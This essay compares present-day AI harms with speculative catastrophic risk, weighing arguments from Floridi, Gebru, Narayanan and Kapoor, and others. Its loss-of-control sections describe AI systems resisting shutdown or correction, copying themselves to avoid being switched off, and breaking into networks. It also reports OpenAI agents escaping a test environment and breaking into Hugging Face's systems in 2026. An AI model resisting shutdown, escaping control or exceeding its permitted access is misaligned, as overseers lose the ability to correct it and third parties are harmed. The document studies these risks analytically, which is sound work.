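# Speculative risks from advanced AI and present-day harms: how the two compare and how to weigh them

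## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people. Some researchers, company heads and philosophers fear that more capable systems could one day harm nearly everyone. People in AI policy and ethics have long disagreed about how much attention this future danger deserves relative to present harms. Critics say that the evidence for a future catastrophe is much weaker than the evidence for present harms, so preventing one should get less time and money. The usual reply is that a catastrophe can deserve attention even on weak evidence if the loss would be large enough.

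Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, a health insurer's automated claims system wrongly refuses to pay for a stroke patient's home care. The harm has a known victim and date, and an auditor with the insurer's records could find the error, trace its cause and count the other patients affected. In the second, set some years from now, AI systems more capable than today's run much of the world's computing and finance. They begin to act secretly against their operators' wishes, and nobody can switch them off. This loss could affect everyone, but because it hasn't happened, there are no victims or records to examine. The evidence consists of a chain of reasoning about what such systems might do and some laboratory results that bear on parts of it.

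### The terms

The insurer's error is a present harm, meaning harm that existing AI systems are already doing to people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, list bias, loss of privacy, surveillance and economic damage as present harms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, add scams, blackmail and fabricated intimate images. They also say that AI failures in medicine could lead to wrongful denial of care, and cite a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

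Advanced-AI risk is the chance that AI systems more capable than today's will cause very large harm. The most extreme such harm is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes roughly this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, would limit the term to extinction, because that is what most people in the public argument have in mind. The wider definition suits this comparison better, since some of the feared outcomes leave people alive but powerless.

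Writers on both sides use these words loosely. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk) point to a 2023 article by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, which treats "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as near-synonyms. They also cite Aidan Gomez, a critic, who groups "doomsday scenarios" with "long-term risks". This is a problem because an AI-assisted cyberattack that kills thousands is a different event from human extinction, and good evidence that such an attack is possible is not good evidence that AI could cause extinction.

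"Risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and that probability multiplied by the event's size. In her example of the last, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and a liability claim costs $500,000 on average, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether a risk is "small" if one means the 1% and the other means the $5,000.

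### Two routes to catastrophe

Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe follow one of two routes. In misuse, people do the harm and AI makes them better at it. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment of 2022 in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and turned it to designing poisons. It produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. The worry is that such help could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. (Accidents usually go under this heading as well.)

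Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The standard argument for this risk starts from the difficulty designers have in stating exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Whatever goal a system ends up with, intermediate aims such as staying in operation and gathering resources will help it achieve that goal. A system that can improve itself may quickly become far more capable. When people notice a problem and try to correct the system, it resists, because being shut down or given a new goal would prevent it from achieving its current one. People fail to correct it if it has become much more capable than they are by then.

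Each of those steps is open to doubt. Bengio and colleagues reduce the matter to three conditions: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must have a tendency to do so, and somebody must deploy them where they have the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems did not meet the first condition.

### What "tenuous" can mean

Critics often call the case for worrying about all this tenuous, or speculative. In the sense that matters here, a claim is speculative when it rests mainly on theory, extrapolation or judgement and not on observed cases of the harm itself. But the charge tends to carry more than that. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Those are two complaints, one about probability and one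 about grounds. At least four go under the same word:

- Nobody has seen it happen. Bengio and colleagues concede that the evidence is uneven: it is robust for AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, while for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.
- It probably won't happen.
- Nobody can say in enough detail how it would happen. The same report lists a lack of detailed threat modelling, meaning worked-out accounts of how the harm would come about, among the gaps in research on loss of control.
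- Nobody can test the claim in time, because the observation that would settle it is the catastrophe.

These complaints need different answers. A lack of past cases matters much less when the mechanism is clear. No two nuclear powers have ever fought an all-out nuclear war, yet few people call that danger tenuous, because the weapons exist and their effects are well known. A detailed scenario answers the complaint about vagueness but can strengthen the one about probability, because each added step might not occur. When a risk can't be tested in time, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench bad policy, and waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

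A probability can rest on poor evidence without being low. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, some red and some black. You know that the first holds 50 of each colour, but you don't know the proportions in the second. If you draw one ball from each urn, the chance of red from the first is 1/2. You have no reason to favour either colour in the second, so 1/2 is a sensible answer there too. The two probabilities are equal, but only the first is based on knowing how many balls of each colour there are. Philosophers call the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight of evidence.

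A little new evidence can change a probability of low weight a lot, in either direction. Suppose you draw a red ball from each urn and put it back. For the first urn, the chance of red on the next draw is still 1/2. For the second, if you began by treating every mix from 0 to 100 red balls as equally likely, the chance rises to about 0.67. After ten reds in ten draws, it is about 0.92. (As a rule of thumb, the chance after *k* reds in *n* draws is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).)

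An insurer might audit ten thousand claims refused by its AI system and find that 5% of the refusals were wrong. A researcher might also put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. Further audits would barely change the insurer's figure, but one surprising year could double or halve the researcher's. The researcher's figure could as easily be too low as too high.

So there are three questions here, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from answering one of them as though it were another:

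1. How good is the evidence?
2. How likely is the harm?
3. What should people do about it?

Thin evidence for an outcome does not make it unlikely, just as not knowing the mix in the unknown urn does not make red rare. Someone who argues "the evidence is thin, so it won't happen" is treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. "It's unlikely, so ignore it" confuses the second question with the third. Most houses never burn down, but most owners insure them anyway. People also make the mistake in reverse, as when they treat the horror of an outcome as a reason to think it probable. The answer to the third question also depends on how large the loss would be, what we would give up by acting, and whether acting would reduce the danger. The usual way to combine these is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the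 results.

### Not simply now against later

The common description of the dispute as one between present and future fits neither side well. Some of the large-scale risks are near. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models headed for public release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

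Some present harms build up slowly and could end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which an AI system causes in one abrupt event, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions to elections, markets and public trust weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any AI system resisting them.

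Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, said that year that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, were different from his and not "existentially serious". If the accumulative account is right, he drew that line too sharply. But the account is itself speculative. The small disruptions are real, but nobody has seen them add up to an irreversible collapse, and anyone who argues from present harms to catastrophe faces the same problem of evidence that the critics complain of. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's more modest conclusion doesn't depend on such a collapse. They argue that researchers should judge each effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without first classifying it as "social" or "catastrophic".

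### From 2014 to 2026

People feared that machines would escape their makers before computers existed; the novelist Samuel Butler wrote about it in 1863. The modern dispute took shape in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking, together with Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* repeated in 2026. Others disputed these fears at the time. The AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly compared the worry in 2015 to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi published an essay against fears of "true AI", by which he meant machines with real intelligence,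 human-like or greater.

The argument reached the general public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments for six months. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but leaders at Meta did not. Kasirzadeh, who later argued that social harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe, also signed it.

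The sentence contains no probability and no evidence. It answers only the third of the three questions, which is probably part of why so many people signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also calls it crucial to address the damage that people already feel, so the statement's publishers were not asking anyone to ignore present harm.

That did not satisfy the critics. On the same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In June, an editorial in *Nature* urged attention to present-day harms, and Gebru asked why anyone should trust people who had invested in AI companies and now warned against the product. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and loss of privacy.

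For a while, governments moved closer to the critics' view. International summits in 2023 and 2024 had focused on safety, but the February 2025 summit in Paris turned away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the change, arguing in part that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level.

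That changed quickly. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that later that month more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for the means to slow AI development if it became necessary. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. He cited the Hugging Face attack and said progress had sped up mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him about the pace. Musk had also backed the 2023 pause letter, but many in the industry had opposed it. Amodei explained the change by saying that the models of 2023 could not act as agents "in any coherent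 way" and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks (quoted in The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*).

The objections changed with the proposal. President Trump called the fears overblown. Smaller AI firms told NPR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), that a slowdown would lock in the lead of the top few companies, and four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. Gebru was no more persuaded than in 2023. In an October 1 interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she called the companies' appeals "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the firms they are meant to restrain. In November, Duran (2026) was still asking, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, whether the whole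 apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme. Such a motive is a good reason to discount a chief executive's predictions, but a weaker reason to discount the break-in at Hugging Face, which the victim disclosed before OpenAI did.

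## The case for putting present harms first

Some people who would put present harms first think an AI catastrophe is close to impossible. Others think one could happen but would still deal with the known harms first. Progress in AI can undermine the first view if it rests on the claim that powerful AI will never come. It does much less damage to the second, which would hold even if powerful AI were on its way.

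### Floridi's argument

Luciano Floridi, who then taught philosophy at Oxford, gave an early and blunt version of the claim that the speculative harms from advanced AI won't happen. His 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* opens with someone entering a dark room in an unknown building. The person could panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. The room stands for the future of AI, the monsters for machines far cleverer than people, and the furniture for the ordinary damage people do when they design or use technology badly.

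The reasoning is fuller in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). Floridi grants that true AI involves no contradiction, which makes it logically possible. But "could" covers very different things. Someone who already feels unwell could be sick tomorrow. The same person could be a butterfly dreaming of being human. Neither statement contradicts itself, but only one is a reason to do anything. Floridi puts true AI with the butterfly and calls it "utterly implausible". He gives several reasons there and in a *Financial Times* article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016):

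- Nobody knows how to begin building true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains.
- Existing machines are not early versions of it. Climbing to the top of a tree isn't a step towards the moon.
- Faster computers don't help. Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, measures computing power and not intelligence. Growth that looks exponential also tends to level off. Floridi borrows a joke from *The Economist*: turkeys went from an average of 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, so at that rate they will be as big as people in 150 years.
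- A conditional is not evidence. If a superintelligence appeared we would be in deep trouble, but the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

Floridi mocks two "churches", the Singularitarians, who expect superintelligence and fear it, and the "AItheists", such as the philosopher John Searle. AItheists hold that computers only shuffle symbols and cannot think, so there is nothing to worry about. Floridi agrees that computers can't think but disagrees that this makes them harmless. A phone can beat a chess master without understanding anything, and other software predicts what people will buy. The serious danger, for him, is that people will misuse such machines to the detriment of much of humanity and the planet. He calls this problem H.A.L., for Humanity At Large, after the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

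So his argument counts only against the risk of loss of control. It gives no reason to think large-scale misuse is unlikely, and he plainly didn't think it was.

### How his premises have fared

Floridi made testable predictions, which not everyone in this debate does. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the prize's gold medal before July 16, 2018, and none did. He also wrote that his robot vacuum cleaner would never book itself a holiday with his credit card. He mocked the program that won the 2015 consolation prize. When a judge told it that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small, it replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia.

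Today's chatbots answer that kind of question easily, and AI agents can find and book a holiday. Floridi was right that we don't understand intelligence, but engineers built capable systems without understanding it, by training very large networks on huge amounts of text. Nobody can fully explain the general abilities that resulted. That ignorance now gives some support to the case for taking speculative risks seriously. Swoboda and colleagues point out that developers still know little about how their models work and that some abilities have come as a surprise, which makes it harder to tell in advance whether a new model is dangerous.

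Some of his other premises have held up better than others. His point about logical possibility stands, but people who worry about AI now have more to go on than that. We don't yet know whether today's methods can lead to far more advanced AI or will reach a dead end. His warning about growth curves is still good advice, although AI could reach or pass human ability before progress levels off. The turkey joke works because we already know what limits the size of a bird, and we don't have that knowledge about AI.

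His claim that machines can act successfully without being intelligent at all has held up best, but it weakens his conclusion. If a machine can do more and more without a mind, it can also escape its makers' control without one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may have had no inner life, and they still got in. Loss of control depends on what a system does, whether or not it counts as true AI.

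Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, put the intelligence of current and foreseeable machines at zero, the same as an abacus, and added that any number of zeros still sums to zero. He listed five tasks that deserved attention instead, including making AI environmentally friendly, sharing the gains and costs of disrupted jobs, and keeping predictive software from undermining people's freedom. He also criticized experts who say that true AI is "not yet" possible. If that were true of the Terminator, he wrote, "we should panic. Immediately." He argued instead that, as far as anyone knows, it will never happen.

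He did say that anything in present or foreseeable computer science that made such machines even remotely plausible would count against him. ChatGPT came out at the end of the same year. Readers who think later models meet his condition should, by his own reasoning, be very worried. Others can keep his argument, but it now depends on a prediction about where a fast-moving technology will stop.

### A version that allows for catastrophe

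Other writers give reasons that don't depend on true AI being implausible. None of them makes every claim below, but together the claims form a stronger case than Floridi's:

1. Existing AI systems are harming people now, and those people have claims against the companies and agencies responsible.
2. We can check whether a remedy for a present harm works. We can't yet check in the same way whether a measure makes an AI catastrophe less likely.
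3. A state may impose heavy costs on people only on grounds that it can justify to them. It can justify rules against documented harms in this way, but not rules that rest on a disputed probability of catastrophe.
4. If the larger danger grows, people will see it coming and have time to act. Much of what they do about present harms will help with it too.
5. Governments, researchers and funders can't do everything at once.

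Therefore present harms should come first, and costly measures against catastrophe should wait for better evidence.

The conclusion leaves room for some research on catastrophe, which several of these writers want. The first four premises need defending, but the fifth is hard to deny as it stands. Whether concern about catastrophe takes anything away from work on present harms is a separate, empirical question.

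### People with claims now

In March 2023, a few days after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper about the dangers of language models, replied in a statement published by Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The people they had in mind were immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They argued that these people should have a say and that the builders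 of a system should answer for what it produces. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The case for putting present harms first is strongest as an argument about justice. When an insurer wrongly refuses a stroke patient home care, the patient has a claim against that insurer. Neither the insurer nor a court or regulator hearing the complaint can answer that claim by pointing to a larger danger elsewhere.

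It is much weaker as a rule for dividing a research budget. The victims of a future catastrophe would be just as real, and if it came within a few decades, many of them would be people alive today. We can't name them, but we can't name the people clean water saves from cholera either. The demand for accountability also applies more widely than the statement applied it. A company that builds a system it may be unable to control is imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they have grounds for complaint even before anything goes wrong.

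### Remedies that can be checked

Suppose an insurer audits 10,000 refusals made by its AI system and finds 500 wrong. It changes the system, and 200 of the next 10,000 refusals are wrong. Anyone with the records can confirm that there were 300 fewer wrongful refusals. Now suppose a safety rule cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 5% to 4%. If the century passed without a catastrophe, we would learn almost nothing about whether the rule had worked, because that outcome had a 95% chance without the rule and a 96% chance with it.

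This is an advantage for work on present harms, because people can drop the remedies that fail and copy those that succeed. But being able to learn more from a measure doesn't mean it does more good, and the safety rule might still be worth far more than the audit. Engineers can also study parts of the speculative risks, for instance by testing in a laboratory whether a safeguard stops a model from doing something dangerous.

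In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper then under review, El Louadi (2025) ranked observable risks above speculative ones. He argued that observable risks required action now and that speculative ones diverted attention to science fiction. He also rated each risk's tractability, or how much people can do about it.

| Risk | Level | Evidence | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Observable | Documented | High |
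| Amplified bias | Observable | Measured | Medium |
| Concentration of power | Observable | Quantified | Low |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Speculative | Hypothetical | Near zero |
| AI that keeps improving itself | Speculative | Unobserved | None at present |

The ranking is useful, but it doesn't quite support the conclusion he draws from it. His figure for the current impact of lost jobs is more than 300 million jobs "at risk". That is a projection, so by his own standard part of the entry should rank lower. Concentration of power is observable but scores low on tractability, so good evidence of a harm doesn't guarantee that working on it will achieve much.

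The entries for speculative risks also describe the situation in November 2025. El Louadi argued then that human researchers had made every major design breakthrough, and that progress was getting more expensive. Yearly spending on research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. In September 2026, Amodei claimed that AI is speeding up its own development, which weighs against El Louadi's argument. Amodei has a commercial interest in that claim, and AI that helps engineers is still some way from AI that improves itself without them. Even so, the entry "none observed" is less certain than it was in November 2025.

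The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In reply to those who say that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, El Louadi argues that sixty years without such an explosion should make us more sceptical that a catastrophe is near. It should, but only a little, because for most of that time computers were far too limited to redesign themselves, so there would have been no explosion even if Good was right.

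### Who decides, and on what grounds

*Nature*'s June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, focused largely on who benefits from talk of doom. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial called for the coming UK summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), which quotes that passage, complained that the editorial dismissed the danger from advanced AI without engaging with it. Price and Connelly (2023) objected more carefully in *Nature and the machines* that an influential journal should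 consider the consequences of being wrong, and that *Nature* had not done so.

Who profits from a fear affects whose interests a policy will serve, though it is weak evidence of whether the fear is justified. A summit that hears only from executives will probably misjudge whose interests its policies would serve.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, takes a more moderate view. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously but refuse to organise policy around artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. They argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable present a political choice as a fact that everyone else must adapt to.

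They object even more to longtermism, which they describe as the idea that far-future effects should dominate our decisions. Even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by virtually endless future generations, outweighs any present concern, so the comparison gives the same answer every time. They say a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. Their alternative includes assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights and testing the systems in local settings. In work on elections in Germany and Switzerland, for example, AlgorithmWatch found that safeguards against misinformation did not effectively protect regional candidates.

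The objection to counting endless future generations is a good one against arguments that rely on them, but the roughly eight billion people alive now are reason enough to worry about an AI catastrophe. Rights don't belong only to present victims either, since a system that kills people violates their rights too. The argument that AI development isn't inevitable has ended up helping those who worry about catastrophe. The AI company employees who asked in 2026 for the means to slow development were also denying that its course is fixed.

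The most serious argument for the third premise comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a government must give people reasons for its policies because it forces them to comply, whereas someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby owes no explanation because people can ignore the odds. In a liberal democracy, they say, the government should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for justification is greater when a policy imposes heavy burdens and some people bear more of them than others. For example, restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and run, would take something valuable from the people and companies that use them. If the government's reason is a probability of extinction, it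 must be able to explain where the number came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can.

They favour government policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. But they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, since restrictions take away freedom.

A commenter under the essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't cut both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can the two be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it? And shouldn't a good policy also help if the risk is high? Both questions are fair, and they expose the main weakness of the argument, which is that it treats restriction as the act that needs justifying and permission as the neutral state. People who might die because a government let a company go ahead could also ask for its reasons. Drug regulators make the manufacturer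 show that a product is safe before they allow its sale. (A drug maker can run a trial, however. Nobody knows how to run one that shows an AI system will never contribute to a catastrophe, so the same rule for AI could amount to a ban.)

The argument still holds in a narrower form. It is strong against a costly ban supported only by an estimate of the chance of doom, but weak against rules that a government can defend with evidence citizens can examine for themselves, such as the break-in at Hugging Face or the companies' 2025 tests of whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons. It also gives little reason to oppose funding research, which restricts nobody.

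### Whether there will be time later

On May 31, 2023, the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, the essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. By that standard, if the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once. The argument is awkward for them, but it assumes that a danger is urgent only if it is near. A danger ten years away is already urgent if preparing for it takes ten years.

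Richards, Agüera y Arcas (who works for Google) and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that there will be time to act. One species usually drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they argue that AI can't currently do any of these to us. People supply AI with electricity, chips and data centres. In their view, a superintelligent system would know that it depended on us, much as we depend on the plants that produce our oxygen, and would want to preserve us. It could do without us only after people had fully automated mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making. That would take a long time, and people could stop at each major step. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another step at which they could stop.

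Swoboda and colleagues answer by separating the checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives from the one before. They think the later checkpoints probably come too late, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, persuade people to help it, and copy itself to many places in case someone tried to switch it off. At the earlier checkpoint, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to. This would be difficult because new abilities are hard to predict and competition rewards companies that play down the risks. No AI laboratory joined the pause requested in the 2023 open letter.

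Their reply about the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining superintelligence as the ability to outwit us at everything, which already implies that such a system would get past our defences. But intelligence alone doesn't build a chip factory, and Richards and colleagues have good reason to say that an AI system with no people to maintain it would soon stop working. That makes it less plausible that a machine acting alone would rapidly cause human extinction. It is a weaker argument against the possibility of a system that leaves people alive and working but no longer in charge, and it doesn't apply to misuse, where the people helping the machine want the harm.

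The weaker half of the checkpoints argument is the claim that people will recognize the warning signs. Somebody has to work out in advance what those signs are, which takes research on catastrophe, the very work the argument is supposed to make less pressing. People may also notice a sign and still not stop. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump called the fears overblown.

Richards and colleagues don't want this research to end, but they deny that AI extinction belongs with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority. They compare it to an asteroid strike, on which the world spends little because the chance is low. But astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of observed small impacts. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI, so we can't give AI extinction the same low priority until we know that its probability is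 low too.

The other half of the fourth premise is that work on present harms will also protect us from the larger danger. This claim often rests on an argument about human failings, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as follows. AI could cause a catastrophe only with the help of human recklessness, ignorance, greed or malice. We already have good reasons to curb those failings, and curbing them will also prevent the catastrophe. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which machines take over. Floridi makes the same point when he says that the problem with AI is H.A.L., or "humanity at large".

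Much of this is right. Careless testing and badly designed rules make both kinds of harm more likely, and fixing them is worthwhile whatever one thinks about superintelligence. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and behave sensibly, but whose results become dangerous only in combination. A defender could call their failure to coordinate a human failing too, but by that standard every harm from technology is a human failing, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most requires studying how the catastrophe might happen. Nuclear war would also result from human folly, but governments still negotiate over warheads and missiles because nobody expects to eliminate folly in time to prevent a war.

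## The case for taking unlikely catastrophes seriously

Someone can think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still think it deserves attention now. People routinely treat smaller dangers this way. The UN's climate panel calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its chance is 5% or less. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, the economist Quiggin (2018) points out that most of the dangers people insure against fall in that range, including car crashes and dying in any given year. He also attributes around half or more of the expected loss from climate change to such outcomes. A rare outcome can contribute that much if it is bad enough. For example, with a 95% chance of losing $1 trillion and a 5% chance of losing $20 trillion, the unlikely outcome accounts for slightly more than half of the expected loss.

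### Expected deaths

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. To get the expected deaths from a danger that would kill them all, we multiply that number by the chance of it happening. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. The table also includes a much lower figure for comparison.

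| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 3% | 246 million |
| 0.38% | about 31 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 |

Nobody thinks that AI will kill exactly 246 million people in this way, since extinction would kill everyone or not happen at all. The figure is an average over the two outcomes, and it puts a small chance of an enormous loss on the same scale as smaller, surer losses. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so 246 million is roughly four years' worth. (The sum treats the catastrophe as if it struck today's population. By 2090, many of the victims would be people not yet born.)

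Expected deaths measure the size of a danger, not how much anyone can reduce it. A safety measure that cut the chance from 3% to 2.9% would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths, while an expensive one that left it at 3% would prevent none.

Multiplying also doesn't improve the evidence behind the forecasts. The first two rows differ by a factor of eight because the forecasts do. But a critic who thinks both forecasts are worthless still needs a reason to use a much lower number. Expected deaths fall below 1,000 only if the chance of extinction is under about 1 in 8 million, and justifying that much confidence would take a lot of evidence.

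Very low estimates are also unreliable, because the argument behind them might be wrong. An argument might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the true chance would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate.

### Future generations

The count so far includes only people alive now, but the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would add everyone who could have lived later. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives about a century, that comes to 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

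In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord draws on Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

Counting the future lives that a catastrophe would prevent is a separate step, and a reader may reject it. Some philosophers hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that someone who never exists loses nothing. Others doubt that future lives would be good on the whole, or that anything done this century would still affect humanity's survival in a million years. Counting so many lives also lets tiny probabilities outweigh everything else, as in the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

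Readers who reject the step can still use the figures in the table, but those who accept it have to answer a complaint from Müller and Spielkamp at AlgorithmWatch that the comparison then gives the same result every time.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Engineers and doctors often reach a similar conclusion without adding up expected deaths. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states their rule this way: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as handy as "correlation is not causation", and he thought *Nature*'s 2023 editorial had overlooked the rule. (He used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he isn't a neutral party.)

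His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one of them asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and the managers then overruled their engineers.

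The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the high figures and management the low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. (Price describes this figure as the safety level that managers aimed for. Feynman presents it as what they believed they had, which is worse.)

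NASA lost *Challenger* on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

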